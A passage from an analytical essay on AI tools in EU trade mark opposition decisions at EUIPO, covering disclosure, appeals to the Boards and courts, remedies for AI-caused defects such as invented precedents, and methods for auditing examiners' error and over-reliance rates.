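McNall's word "principally" leaves room for other uses that he did not describe, and he did not explain how he checked the summaries or whether he read the documents first. The rest of the decision is better evidence that he thought for himself. He found both sides' positions too polarised and chose a middle course. He ordered HMRC to search again for letters to and from the taxpayers and their advisers, refused access to its internal documents, and set a deadline on his own initiative. He also declined to draw anything from a related case that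 HMRC relied on. The person deciding an opposition can likewise show independence by explaining why a precedent does not fit.

### Recording AI use

McNall volunteered his account. Where nobody is required to keep one, an office that receives a complaint may have to reconstruct what happened. For example, a Polish company applied unsuccessfully for funding from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and suspected that the outside experts had used AI to prepare their reviews. EISMEA, the agency in charge, investigated and found that some had used it to edit their reviews and research background information.

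The company complained in October 2025, and Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry the following February, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning AI use in evaluation of EU funding proposals* (2026). In her opening letter, published as the European Ombudsman's *How the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency (EISMEA)*, she found that EISMEA had explained its evaluation clearly and reasonably. She did not open an inquiry into the company's claim for damages over confidential information, but she did investigate the general rules. Among other things, she asked whether experts had to disclose their use of AI to the agency, and whether EISMEA looked into such use on its own initiative or only after complaints.

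On 30 October 2026, Anjinho asked the Commission to improve the recording of AI use by these experts and to further strengthen accountability and transparency (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation*, 2026). The Ombudsman cannot impose binding orders, and this request does not concern EUIPO. But the Ombudsman can also investigate EUIPO, which is an EU body, and an opponent who suspected that a tool had decided its case could ask much the same questions. EUIPO might find them easier to answer than EISMEA did, because its examiners use the office's own software, which can keep a log, while outside experts may use any chatbot on their own computers.

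A log would not include some AI contributions. For example, if an examiner asks a general-purpose chatbot to shorten the paragraph on goods, the goods comparison tool has no record of it. The examiner has to cover such uses in their own sentence in the record.

### Whether to tell the parties

Keeping a record leaves open whether a party may see it in the file on appeal and, separately, whether EUIPO should volunteer the information in the decision.

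The best practical reason to tell the parties about the tool is that they are well placed to find mistakes. Neither the dairy nor the jam maker knows how the tool works, but once the jam maker knows that the finding came from a nine-year-old decision about cooked fruits, it has every reason to read that decision. Citing the precedent in the reasons achieves much of this. Stating that software selected the precedent may also lead the party to look for contrary decisions that the search missed.

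Secrecy also encourages suspicion, as in a British tax dispute. In December 2023, Thomas Elsbury, who specialises in tax relief for research and development, asked HMRC whether its compliance team used language models. Tax Journal's *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims* reports that he suspected this because HMRC's rejection letters were uniform and shared certain patterns. SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025) reports that HMRC first confirmed it held relevant information but withheld it. HMRC later declined to confirm or deny any use because it said an answer could help fraudsters.

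The tribunal ordered HMRC to answer. The accounting firm Crowe reports that Judge Alexandra Marks found Elsbury's arguments compelling, including that secrecy undermines taxpayers' trust and could deter legitimate claims. The order did not establish that HMRC had used AI, and uniform letters can also come from a human template. This uncertainty is a reason for openness, because an office that has not used AI on a case can say so and end the argument. HMRC's concern about fraud barely applies to oppositions, because the criteria for comparing goods are already public. An applicant could perhaps word its list of goods to steer a prediction towards "dissimilar", but applicants already choose their wording with the earlier marks in mind.

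A better argument against disclosure is that decisions should be judged by their reasons. Nobody expects judges to list the textbooks or colleagues they consulted, and officials think more freely if their first ideas stay private. If every decision mentioned AI, losing parties might attack the tool instead of the finding, and the delay would harm the other side. A notice that AI "may have assisted" would also soon appear on every decision, so readers would learn nothing from it.

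These objections are persuasive against disclosing every use of AI and against publishing the examiner's provisional note, but they are much weaker where a tool has suggested the answer to a disputed question that decides the case. A textbook does not propose a finding for the particular file, and a colleague who does can be named as a member of the Division. EUIPO could therefore disclose findings that a tool suggested and reasons that it drafted on decisive points, but not spelling checks or ordinary searches. Two sentences would be enough in the VELMORA decision: "An AI tool suggested that the goods were similar to a low degree, citing the earlier decision discussed above. The Opposition Division read that decision and did not follow the suggestion, because the opponent submitted no comparable evidence."

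If a tool finds a fact that neither side has addressed and the Division wants to rely on it, the Division must let the parties comment before it decides, even if it is allowed to use the fact. Disclosing the fact in the final decision would be too late for them to respond. The same rule applies when a person finds the fact.

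## How appeal bodies and courts can review the decision

If the Opposition Division relies on a fact that the parties had no chance to discuss, the losing side can appeal. It doesn't need to know whether a person or an AI tool introduced the fact, because appeal bodies examine the decision and the file. Knowing about the tool matters mainly when the reasons look sound but the party objects that nobody at EUIPO thought about them.

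Suppose the Division had issued the flawed version of the VELMORRA decision. That version refused the jam maker's application on the ground that dairies "often produce both" kinds of product, a claim based on 14 catalogues from a dispute between other parties.

### From the Opposition Division to the Court of Justice

The jam maker would first appeal to one of EUIPO's Boards of Appeal. The main deadlines are in the European Union's Trade Mark Regulation.

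| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notice of appeal to a Board, with a fee of €720 | Two months after notification of the Division's decision |
| Statement of grounds, which explains what is wrong with the decision | Four months after the same notification |
| Action before the General Court | Two months after notification of the Board's decision |
| Appeal to the Court of Justice, with a request to admit it | Two months after notification of the General Court's judgment |

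Under EUIPO's *Rules of Procedure of the Boards of Appeal* (2020), a party cannot get more time to file the notice of appeal or the statement of grounds. An appeal suspends the Division's decision, so the refusal of VELMORRA would have no effect while the Board considered the case.

The General Court's judgment is final in most cases, because since May 2019 the Court of Justice has admitted appeals in EUIPO cases only if they raise an issue that is significant for the unity, consistency or development of EU law. It admitted the first such appeal, brought by EUIPO itself, in December 2021. A dispute about whether AI-drafted reasons can satisfy the duty to state reasons might meet this test, but a mistake in comparing kefir with jam would not.

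### What full review covers

A Board of Appeal reviews the case in full and may replace the decision. Under Article 71 of the Regulation, it can use any power that the Division had or send the case back. In *Kaul v Bayer* (2007), the Court of Justice held that the Board must examine the merits of the opposition afresh, on both the facts and the law. The jam maker can therefore argue that the goods are dissimilar without having to show that the Division behaved unreasonably.

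But Article 27 of EU Delegated Regulation 2018/625, which contains detailed rules on oppositions and appeals, limits the Board's review to the grounds raised in the statement of grounds and in any cross-appeal from the other side. The Board may raise other legal points only if they concern essential procedural requirements or if it must resolve them to apply the EU Trade Mark Regulation correctly. A jam maker that challenged only the comparison of the signs could not count on the Board to review the comparison of the goods.

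*Kaul* concerned new evidence on appeal. A company that owned the mark CAPOL for chemicals used to preserve food had opposed an application for ARCOL and lost. Before the Board, it argued for the first time that CAPOL was well known, and it submitted a declaration from its managing director and a list of customers. The Board believed that it could not consider this evidence, but the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) ruled that it had to. The Court of Justice held that the Board had discretion over whether to consider the evidence and had failed to exercise it.

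Article 27(4) now limits that discretion. New evidence must appear relevant to the outcome, and the party must have a valid reason for not submitting it earlier. One valid reason is that the evidence contests a finding the Division made of its own motion. The jam maker could use this rule to submit evidence about what dairies sell, because the dairy had never claimed that dairies make jam. In *EUIPO v European Food* (2018), the Court of Justice held that evidence is not always late just because a party first submits it to the Board.

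### What legality review covers

The General Court reviews the legality of the Board's decision, not the Division's. Article 72 lists the possible grounds, including infringement of the Regulation and of an essential procedural requirement. If the Board has made its own comparison of kefir and jam, it no longer matters much how the Division reached its finding. But if the Board merely endorses the Division's decision, the Court can read the two sets of reasons together, so its review may cover a paragraph that an AI tool drafted at first instance.

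Legality review is less deferential than it sounds. In *Les Éditions Albert René* (2008), the Court of Justice accepted that the General Court may fully review whether a Board has classified the facts correctly, including whether it was right about similarity. Chapin reports one such case in *EU General Court sheds light on assessment of similarity of goods*. A Board had found a likelihood of confusion between LUMIQS and earlier LUMIX marks, but in 2019 the General Court held that the goods were not similar at all.

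The Court is much stricter about new material. In the endocrinology journal case, *Societatea Română de Endocrinologie v EUIPO* (2026), it refused to look at an extract from the society's own website because the society had not submitted it to EUIPO. In *Westermann v EUIPO* (2016), the Court of Justice confirmed that the General Court cannot annul a Board's decision on grounds that arose after the decision. So if EUIPO withdrew a faulty tool a month after the Board's decision, the withdrawal would not in itself help the jam maker. The fault would have existed earlier, but the jam maker might have to prove it with documents the Board never saw. The jam maker could argue that nobody can be expected to give a Board evidence about the Board's own conduct, and that argument seems fairly strong.

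The General Court can annul or alter a decision. It alters a decision only if the established facts and the law already determine what the Board should have decided, according to the Court of Justice's 2011 *Edwin* judgment. Deutsch (2024) describes a dispute about a Labkable mark for electric cables in which the General Court found a likelihood of confusion and upheld the opposition itself. If the General Court only annuls the decision, the case returns to the Boards, normally to members who did not take it.

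### Five defects and their remedies

A party could raise any of the following defects against a decision made without AI, but AI makes some of them more likely or harder to notice.

| Defect | What the party must show | Whether the Board's full review cures it | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong similarity finding | Which factor the decision got wrong, such as purpose or usual producer | Yes, if the party contests the finding | The Board replaces the finding; the General Court annuls or alters the Board's decision |
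| Missing or generic reasons | That the reasons don't explain the finding | Usually, because the Board writes its own reasons | The General Court annuls the Board's decision if its reasons are also inadequate |
| Material the parties never saw | That the decision relied on it and that their comments might have changed the outcome | Usually, if the party learns about it in time to respond | The Board hears the parties or disregards the material, and may refund the appeal fee |
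| Invented precedent | That the decision cited does not exist and that the finding depends on it | Yes | The Board disregards it, or EUIPO revokes its own decision |
| Officials who did not really decide | Concrete evidence of how they reached the decision | Mostly, if the Board's members decide for themselves | A new decision by the Board; annulment if the Board has the same defect |

### A wrong finding about the goods

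A party that challenges a similarity finding has to give specific arguments against it. The endocrinology society argued that its journal and the delivery of magazines targeted the same doctors, and that the two organisations had close professional connections. The General Court replied that goods and services for the same public are not necessarily similar. It also noted that the society had not specifically challenged the Board's findings on the nature, purpose and distribution channels of the goods and services, or disputed the finding that delivery companies do not make or sell the magazines.

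AI drafting could make such an appeal more expensive. A language model can write five reasons for dissimilarity as easily as one, and a careful appellant has to answer them all, since a court may rely on any reason the appellant leaves uncontested. The appellant can therefore use the statement of grounds to separate the reasons that the file supports from those that merely sound plausible. In the VELMORRA case, the jam maker could point out that no document in the file supports the words "often produce both".

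A decision can also be too vague about the degree of similarity. In a dispute between Rain Garden Germany and Novaresine, according to the law firm FRKelly, the General Court criticised the Board for not determining precisely enough how similar the goods were. The Court itself treated the degree of similarity as high, annulled the Board's decision and dismissed Novaresine's appeal. A tool that returns "similar to a low or average degree" would leave the examiner with the same problem, because the final weighing depends on whether the degree is low or average.

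If the Division stopped after finding the goods dissimilar and the Board disagrees, someone still has to compare the signs. The Board can do this itself, which is faster, but the parties then get only one full examination of the signs. If the Board sends the case back, Article 71(2) binds the Division to the Board's reasoning as long as the facts are the same. The Division could not find the goods dissimilar again on the ground that its tool still predicted that result.

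### Missing or generic reasons

The duty to state reasons protects even a party that knows nothing about the tool, because the General Court can raise a failure to give reasons on its own initiative. In the endocrinology case, the society's action relied only on the likelihood-of-confusion rule, but in December 2025 the Court asked the parties for their observations on the reasoning in the Board's decision. It later dismissed the action.

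EUIPO also cannot normally supply missing reasons once the case is in court. The Court of Justice said in *Elf Aquitaine* (2011) that a party must in principle receive the reasons with the decision, not during the court proceedings. If a Board had written only that kefir and jam were similar "in view of all relevant factors", EUIPO could not make up for this by producing the AI tool's explanation two years later.

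Generic reasons are harder to challenge than missing ones. EU courts allow a decision-maker to leave some reasoning implicit and do not require an answer to every argument. They also allow it to give the same reasons for a group of goods, provided the group is sufficiently homogeneous. An examiner may therefore deal with jam, marmalade and fruit spreads in one paragraph. If a tool had grouped jam with frozen fish because both are food, a single paragraph covering both would probably not explain the finding for either.

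The test concerns what readers can learn from the decision, so it cannot detect every case of deference. A fluent draft may satisfy it even if nobody considered the goods. The duty to examine the case carefully requires more. In *Hacker-Pschorr Bräu v EUIPO* (2023), the General Court repeated that EUIPO must examine all the relevant particulars of a case "with care and impartiality" and gather the information it needs to exercise its discretion. A well-written decision could breach this duty if it ignores the applicant's only argument about dairies.

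### Earlier decisions and the Similarity Tool

*EUIPO v Puma* (2018) concerned how much EUIPO has to explain when it departs from its earlier decisions. Puma had opposed a leaping cat logo for machines that process wood, aluminium and PVC. To prove that its own leaping cat had a reputation, it relied partly on three decisions from 2010 and 2011 in which EUIPO had found that it did. The Board did not discuss these decisions and said only that earlier practice did not bind it.

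The General Court annulled the Board's decision, and the Court of Justice rejected EUIPO's appeal. The Board should have explained why the earlier findings no longer counted or asked Puma for more evidence. EUIPO objected that Puma had not resubmitted the evidence from the earlier cases. This objection failed, partly because some of the earlier decisions described that evidence in detail, so the Board should have known it existed.

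The decisions Puma relied on concerned the reputation of the same marks, a factual question that did not depend on the new application. The precedent in the VELMORRA case is weaker because it concerned other parties and other evidence. A Board that departed from it would need only a sentence or two to explain why.

*Puma* concerned decisions a party had cited, but an AI search tool may show an examiner a contrary decision that neither side has found. The duty to consider similar decisions may not be limited to those the parties cite, but a party can hardly complain that EUIPO ignored a decision the party doesn't know about. Parties should therefore search for contrary decisions themselves and cite the best ones, which also forces EUIPO to explain why it rejects any of them.

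EUIPO requires its examiners to follow the Similarity Tool, but the tool has less authority on appeal. The law firm Marks & Clerk reports that a Board treated it as persuasive but not binding in an appeal about alcoholic and non-alcoholic drinks. The General Court went further in *Hacker-Pschorr*, where the brewery had ticked the box for identical marks and goods on EUIPO's online form, but not the one for likelihood of confusion. EUIPO's Guidelines instructed examiners to consider likelihood of confusion anyway. The Board refused to do so, and EUIPO itself asked the Court to annul that decision. The Court rejected the brewery's arguments and held that the Guidelines are not binding law and that it judges the Boards' decisions only under the Regulation as the EU courts interpret it.

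The examiner must therefore follow the database entry. The Board may find it persuasive, but it cannot settle the matter in court. At every stage, an AI prediction based on neighbouring entries deserves less weight than an exact entry. A party that loses because of an entry or a prediction should argue about the goods, not about whether EUIPO followed its own tool.

The drinks case also shows a problem with using outputs as evidence. The applicant submitted a screenshot from the Similarity Tool that was alleged to be misleading. A screenshot shows only what its maker chose to include. The same will apply to AI outputs, and a party that submits one should give the exact terms it entered, the date and the full list of results so the other side can repeat the search.

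### Material the parties never saw

Under settled case-law, the right to be heard in Article 94(1) covers the facts and legal material behind a decision but not the conclusion the office intends to reach, so an examiner doesn't have to send the parties a draft.

It is unclear which side of this line an AI suggestion falls on. EUIPO could argue that "kefir and jam are similar to a low degree" is a provisional conclusion, like a first view that one examiner shares with another. A party could reply that no official held this view when the tool produced it, so it is closer to an outside expert's opinion. It is probably better to treat the parts of the output separately. The suggested degree of similarity resembles a conclusion, while a claim about what dairies sell is factual material, whether it comes from a tool, a colleague or an old file.

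A breach of the right to be heard leads to annulment only if the outcome might otherwise have been different, as the Court of Justice held in *M.G. and N.R.* (2013), a case about detained migrants. The jam maker could meet this test without proving that it would have won. It could explain what it would have said about the catalogues, for instance that stewed fruit in a yoghurt pot is a different product from jam.

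A party may have trouble getting the tool's output. The Boards' Rules of Procedure give both sides access to everything submitted in their case and to EUIPO's decisions in it, including documents marked confidential, but nobody submits an AI suggestion. Article 114(4) of the Regulation allows EUIPO to withhold draft decisions and other internal documents used to prepare a decision, and a prediction or AI draft would fit that description fairly well.

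The case for keeping officials' first ideas private is weaker for a program's output, because a program has no opinions to protect. Article 114(4) permits but doesn't require EUIPO to withhold such documents, so the office could release the tool's output and keep the examiner's notes confidential. A party could also request the output under the EU's general rules on access to documents, although those rules protect internal deliberations too.

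Once a party knows about the material, the Board's full review usually cures the defect. The Board can send the output to both sides and invite comments under Article 70(2), or decide without relying on the output. It may also refund the €720 appeal fee if the Division committed a substantial procedural violation and a refund would be fair, so that the party doesn't pay for a hearing it should have had earlier.

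### An invented precedent

A citation to a decision that doesn't exist is the easiest AI mistake to prove, because EUIPO publishes its decisions in a searchable database and the losing party can look up the number in a few minutes.

The Board disregards the invented precedent and decides without it whether the goods are similar. The General Court would also ask whether the finding depended on the precedent. If a Board's decision gave two other good reasons for finding kefir and jam dissimilar, the mistake would probably not change the result. But if the false precedent were the only support for the claim that dairies make jam, the finding could not stand.

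EUIPO could also act without waiting for an appeal. If the examiner had cited a real decision but mistyped its number, Article 102 would allow a correction. A decision based on a nonexistent precedent might qualify for revocation under Article 103 as an obvious error. Revocation ends any pending appeal, and the appellant gets the appeal fee back. The parties would then need a new decision.

An invented precedent also suggests that nobody looked up the cited decision, which gives the party a concrete reason to ask what else was left unchecked.

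### Officials who did not really decide

The most serious allegation is the hardest to prove because EU courts presume that the acts of EU bodies are lawful, and three names on a decision support that presumption.

The closest precedent is *Commission v BASF* (1994). The European Commission had fined a group of plastics producers for running a cartel. The Commissioners had to adopt such decisions together, but the text the producers received differed from the adopted text in more than spelling and grammar. The Court of Justice annulled the decision. It held that the Commissioners had to adopt the reasons as well as the result, because a reader can understand the result only in light of the reasons.

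The judgment relied on the Commission's special character as a collective body, so it applies to an Opposition Division only by analogy. Still, it suggests a sensible limit on letting software edit a decision. Once the three members have agreed on a text, they may let software correct its grammar. But if the software also adds a reason, such as the words "often produce both", and nobody notices, the members have not adopted that reason, even though their names appear under the decision.

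A party would find it much harder to challenge a text that all three members read and approved without thinking. Unlike the producers in *BASF*, it would have no second version to compare with the decision. It would need a log, an internal message or signs in the decision itself, such as the name of a party from another case or an answer to an argument nobody made.

Proving this allegation before the Board would gain the party little. If the Board's members read the file and decide for themselves, the party gets the human judgement that was missing, and if they find the goods dissimilar, the jam maker wins regardless of what happened in the Division. The party still gets only one of the two careful examinations it should have had. It could ask the Board to send the case back, but that would take longer and might produce the same result. The allegation becomes more useful in the General Court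 if the party can show that the Board's members did not decide for themselves either.

### Proving that AI was used

No EU court appears to have decided in a published judgment whether a trade mark decision is unlawful because AI wrote it or its reasons. Courts in Canada and Italy have considered related complaints but started from different questions.

In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an applicant refused a work permit argued that software called Chinook had in effect made the decision, and that nobody had shown it to be reliable. Canada's immigration department uses Chinook to display and process applications in bulk, and describes it as a tool based on Microsoft Excel that does not contain AI. The Federal Court accepted that AI had assembled some of the input but found that a visa officer had made the decision. The court judged the refusal by whether it was reasonable, because a different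 approach would "elevate process over substance". Later applicants who complained about Chinook have mostly failed too, unless they could point to a flaw in the decision itself.

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, paid more attention to the process in judgment 8472/2019. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts around the country, and some had to move far from home. The court allowed public bodies to use algorithms, even for decisions that involve discretion, but set conditions. People must be able to find out that an algorithm is used and how it works, including what data it relies on and what priorities it applies. A human must be able to check its result and confirm or reject it. The algorithm must not discriminate. A company that supplies an algorithm to a public body must accept this transparency. The court ruled for the teachers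 and treated the fact that no one could understand how the posts had been assigned as a defect in itself.

These judgments conflict less than they seem to, because the Canadian officer had given reasons that the court could review, whereas nobody could explain the Italian teachers' postings. An opposition decision always comes with reasons, so it is closer to the Canadian case. The Italian approach would become more relevant if those reasons were written afterwards to justify a prediction that nobody at EUIPO could reconstruct.

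The Canadian approach works well before a Board of Appeal, which can correct a bad decision without asking how it came about. It protects parties less in a court that reviews only legality, especially where two reasonable officials could disagree. Such a court might uphold a finding as the officials' judgement even though they never exercised any. The Italian conditions would help because they give parties a right to ask about the tool before they can prove that anything went wrong.

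In the EU, a party with some evidence could first ask EUIPO directly and record the answer, or the refusal to answer, in its statement of grounds. If the case reaches the General Court, the party can ask the judges to put the question to EUIPO. The judges can require EUIPO to answer questions or produce documents, much as they asked for observations on the reasoning in the endocrinology case. A citation to a nonexistent decision would be a much better basis for the request than a paragraph that sounds like AI, which is unlikely to persuade them.

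### What a second look is worth if both instances use the same tool

Full review can cure many defects because different people look at the case again. It would be less valuable if those people first saw the same AI prediction as the original decision-maker. This could happen, because under EUIPO's action plan for the Boards of Appeal, the Boards want to use AI for case-law research, drafting assistance and consistency, and to engage with AI initiatives developed elsewhere in the office. They also plan to reuse first-instance work where it can improve quality and consistency on appeal.

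The Boards already have a drafting tool, the Appeal Drafting Editor, which inserts standard paragraphs maintained by groups of Board staff. They are also preparing a separate AI adoption plan with pilot projects, including search engines that retrieve relevant precedents. A planned system for tracking case-law may use AI to recognise patterns and label cases. None of these plans shows that a Board would see the Division's similarity prediction.

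An appeal may correct fewer errors if the Division and the Board follow the same AI tool. Suppose, for illustration, that the Division wrongly decides the comparison of goods in 10% of a group of cases, that the Board would also go wrong in 10% working alone, and that the losing side always appeals. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong in only 1% of the cases. If both made the same mistakes because they followed the same tool, both would be wrong in 10%, and the appeals would correct none of the Division's errors. The true figure would lie between the two, and probably above 1% even without AI, because some comparisons are difficult for everyone.

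An appeal reduces the danger in two ways. The appellant's statement of grounds challenges the finding, so the Board's members start with an argument against the tool's suggestion. In the Dutch experiments, most people followed the evidence when it clearly contradicted the score. The members also have time to compare the decision with both parties' arguments about it. But neither helps much if the appellant has missed the mistake.

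The Boards plan to replace EUIPO's public case-law database with Case Law View, an AI-enhanced search platform for officials, lawyers and judges. This should help parties find good precedents. But if the search ranks an important decision about kefir too low, the examiner, the Board and both sides' lawyers may all miss it. A wrong finding could also be repeated if the Board upholds it and EUIPO adds the decision to the tool's data, because the next prediction would then have an appeal decision to support it.

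The Boards' stated safeguards are sensible but general. In their plan, the Boards promise to protect judicial independence and fundamental procedural rights, to build in transparency and fairness, and to follow EUIPO's ethical standards. AI is supposed to complement the members' expertise, not replace it. Other measures could help indirectly, such as internal debates about unusual cases, more use of the enlarged Grand Board for difficult legal questions, and user feedback on the quality of decisions. But the plan does not explain how a Board would notice an error it shares with the Division.

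Some of the plan's aims may conflict. The Boards want closer cooperation with the first instance to make EUIPO's decisions more consistent. Parties benefit when two Boards treat the same goods alike, and shared tools can help with that. But a party appeals because it wants someone to question the first decision, and a tool that brings the two instances into agreement will not always make their decisions more accurate. According to the plan, cases are also becoming more complex, with longer submissions and more evidence, partly because parties and their lawyers use AI. Board members who have less time for each file will have more reason to rely on a ready-made answer.

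The Boards could keep most of the benefits by changing the order of work. The member who prepares the case would read the statement of grounds and the file, record a provisional finding on the disputed goods, and only then open the tool. The Boards already intend to examine how AI can support quality control, and software that compares a finished finding with past decisions would fit this order. For findings that decide the outcome, a member could also run a second search with a different tool or check the relevant decisions by hand.

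EUIPO's management could not impose this on the Boards, because their members decide independently. The Presidium, which organises the Boards' work, could include it in their Rules of Procedure. The action plan includes a review of those rules, with stakeholder consultation, so trade mark owners and their lawyers will be able to ask for it.

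## How an office can find errors that nobody appeals

The Boards of Appeal can correct only decisions that a losing party appeals. Most opposition decisions never reach a Board, so an office that wants to know how often its examiners and their tools are wrong has to look for mistakes itself.

### What appeal figures measure

EUIPO's *2023 Consolidated Annual Activity Report* gives the number of oppositions the office decided, the number of appeals against those decisions, and the share of appealed decisions that the Boards confirmed.

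| Year | Opposition decisions | Appeals filed | Appeals per 100 decisions | Confirmed by the Boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 6,469 | 1,119 | 17 | 74% |
| 2022 | 7,276 | 1,303 | 18 | 77% |
| 2023 | 7,881 | 1,341 | 17 | 69% |

The 31% in the last column for 2023 covers only decisions that parties chose to appeal, and they presumably prefer to appeal doubtful decisions or ones worth a lot of money. It is therefore not an error rate for all opposition decisions. The Boards appear to overturn about 5% of all decisions at least in part (17% × 31%). This figure would understate the error rate if parties left other wrong decisions unappealed. It is also approximate, because the Boards often decide an appeal in a later year than the original decision.

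A reversal does not always correct a mistake, because the Board may have seen new evidence or may itself be wrong. About 11.5% of the Boards' decisions go to the General Court, according to Humphreys's *Recent updates from the EUIPO’s Boards of Appeal* (2024), slides by the Boards' acting president. In 2023 the Court confirmed 90% of the opposition decisions it reviewed, but those too were only the cases that parties chose to appeal. A confirmed decision can also contain a mistake. If the Division wrongly followed the tool in calling the goods dissimilar, the Board can still confirm the rejection of the opposition because the signs are too different.

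Blaming AI for the fall from 77% to 69% would be equally rash. EUIPO released a new AI-assisted version of its goods comparison tool in 2023, but an appeal takes many months, so examiners had probably made many of the decisions behind the 69% before they had that version.

At the European Patent Office (EPO), appealed cases can look very different from audited ones. Around 60% of its two-party appeals succeed in whole or in part, according to Reddie & Grose's *EPO Board of Appeal Activity* (2026). The EPO's internal auditors, however, found no problem with validity in 88.8% of the granted files they checked in 2025. The appeals and the audit concern different decisions, so the gap doesn't only reflect which cases get appealed. Still, the appeals alone would give a much worse impression of the EPO's granted patents than the audit does.

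### A thousand decisions, 80 hidden errors

In an invented example, an office makes 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. Parties appeal 20% of the wrong decisions and 8% of the right ones. The Boards therefore see 20 wrong decisions and 72 right ones. Even if they decide every appeal correctly, they reverse 20 decisions and the other 80 errors stand.

The office would see only the 92 appeals and 20 reversals. Quite different error rates can produce exactly the same figures:

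| Wrong decisions out of 1,000 | Share of wrong decisions appealed | Share of right decisions appealed | Appeals | Reversals | Errors that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 7.5% | 92 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 20% | 8% | 92 | 20 | 80 |
| 200 | 10% | 9% | 92 | 20 | 180 |

Better appeal statistics cannot solve this problem, because the missing number is how many wrong decisions parties accept.

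AI could make the figures even more misleading. Suppose a drafting tool makes wrong decisions more persuasive, so that parties appeal only 10% of them instead of 20%. The Boards now review 10 wrong decisions and 72 right ones, and the confirmation rate rises from 78% to 88%. The office has made as many mistakes as before, but 90 of them now stand instead of 80.

Parties may accept a wrong decision for many reasons, for example because the mark is worth less than the lawyer's bill or because the company has already chosen another name. In the UK, parties often seem to give up before any decision. Applicants defended only about 32% of the oppositions filed there between January 2022 and June 2023, according to the official release *Statistics on undefended oppositions, no decision and ending with a hearing* (2024).

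Many EUIPO oppositions also end without a decision that anyone could appeal. Marks & Clerk's *EUIPO trade mark filings 2023-2024* counts 11,761 of these in 2023, about 60% of the oppositions that ended that year, and 7,880 that ended with a decision. The firm thinks the parties often settled. If so, EUIPO's mistakes could affect these cases too, because parties negotiate with the likely decision in mind. A jam maker that knew examiners usually find jam similar to kefir might withdraw its application, even if those findings were wrong.

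### Deciding a random sample again

An office can estimate its error rate most directly by picking decisions at random and having other qualified people decide the cases again. These reviewers should see the parties' submissions but not the AI suggestion or the original decision, since either could influence them.

The required sample size is approximately n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d², where p is the expected error rate, d is the acceptable margin, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. With a margin of two percentage points, n is about 456 for an error rate of 5% and about 864 for an error rate of 10%. The total number of decisions makes little difference unless it is small. EUIPO would have to re-decide less than 6% of a year's oppositions, while an office with 1,000 decisions a year would still have to re-decide about 313.

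If two reviewers each spend an hour per case on the comparison of goods, 456 cases take 912 hours, or roughly half a working year for one person. A third reviewer would have to settle disagreements, and re-deciding each opposition in full would take longer.

The reviewers can also be wrong. If they catch every real error but also mark 3% of the right decisions as wrong, they will report an error rate of almost 8% when the true rate is 5%. The three law students who audited the Los Angeles default judgments often disagreed, and the similarity of two trade marks leaves more room for disagreement than the date of a last payment. Reviewers should therefore be able to classify a finding as arguable, and the office should report how often they disagreed. Some reviewers should come from outside the office, because examiners who have used the tool for years may have learned to make the same mistakes.

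A random sample of this size would contain only about 23 wrong decisions, too few to show which goods lead to the most errors. The office could include a larger share of cases in which a suggestion of "dissimilar" ended the opposition. It would then have to give those cases less weight when calculating the overall error rate.

An audit a year after the decision does little for an opponent, because the two months for an appeal have passed and EUIPO can revoke a decision only for an obvious error. The office could instead draw the sample after the three members have agreed on a text but before it notifies the parties. If the reviewers reach a different result, the members reconsider the case and decide it themselves. The members must not know in advance which cases the office will pick, or they might take extra care with those. The audit should also count errors in the text the members first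 agreed on, since otherwise the statistics would omit every error the audit corrected.

### Planting wrong suggestions

A random sample of decisions shows how often they are wrong, but not how well examiners catch the tool's mistakes. An office can test this by giving examiners files with suggestions it knows to be wrong. If they accept 85 of 100 such suggestions, the estimated over-reliance rate (the share of wrong suggestions accepted) is 85%, plus or minus 7 percentage points at 95% confidence. Using about 544 wrong suggestions would reduce the margin to 3 points.

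These margins assume that the 100 answers are independent. If ten examiners each judge ten wrong suggestions, a few of them can shift the result by being careless or very careful. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between one examiner's answers, the margin grows from 7 points to about 12. Testing many examiners on a few files each is therefore better.

The time the test takes depends on how closely it resembles normal work. If the real tool is wrong 10% of the time, a realistic test with 100 wrong suggestions needs 1,000 files. At 15 minutes each, that is 250 hours of examiners' time, plus the work of preparing the files and agreeing on the right answers. A test in which half of the suggestions are wrong needs only 200 files and 50 hours, but examiners would soon notice the frequent mistakes and check more carefully than usual.

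An office can also overestimate how well its examiners catch errors if it plants mistakes that are too obvious, such as a suggestion that kefir is similar to cement. It is better to plant mistakes that the tool has actually made, such as relying on a precedent whose outcome depended on missing evidence. A comparison group should decide the same files without a suggestion.

An office should never plant a wrong suggestion in a live case. If the examiner accepted it, a company could lose its trade mark because of an error the office introduced deliberately. Relying on a supervisor to correct the error before the decision went out would make the party's rights depend on one more human check. Testing examiners on copies of closed files with changed names avoids this danger, although they may take more care when they know it is a test. They would have less reason to do so if the office told them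 that tests take place and used the results to improve the tool and working conditions instead of ranking individuals.

### Comparing decisions made with and without the tool

An office can test whether examiners decide better with a tool by randomly choosing which cases get a suggestion. A simple comparison of decisions from before and after the tool's introduction would not separate its effect from those of changes in staff, workload and case-law.

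The simplest version compares only the outcomes. If examiners find the goods dissimilar in 25% of cases with the tool and 20% without it, and both groups are large, the tool is changing decisions. Reviewers then have to re-decide cases from both groups to find out which group's decisions are right.

| Error rate without the tool | Error rate with the tool | Decisions needed in each group | Reviewers' hours for both groups |
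|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | About 430 | About 1,700 |
| 5% | 7% | About 2,200 | About 8,800 |

The table assumes two reviewer-hours per decision and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The larger study would need more than half of the opposition decisions EUIPO took in 2023. A small study that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that a tool is harmless.

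The average can also hide opposite effects. The tool might prevent 20 mistakes by finding forgotten precedents and cause 20 others by suggesting bad analogies. The total would not change, but different parties would lose. An office should therefore compare the kinds of error as well as their number. It also has to check that examiners in the group without suggestions don't open the tool anyway or ask a colleague who has.

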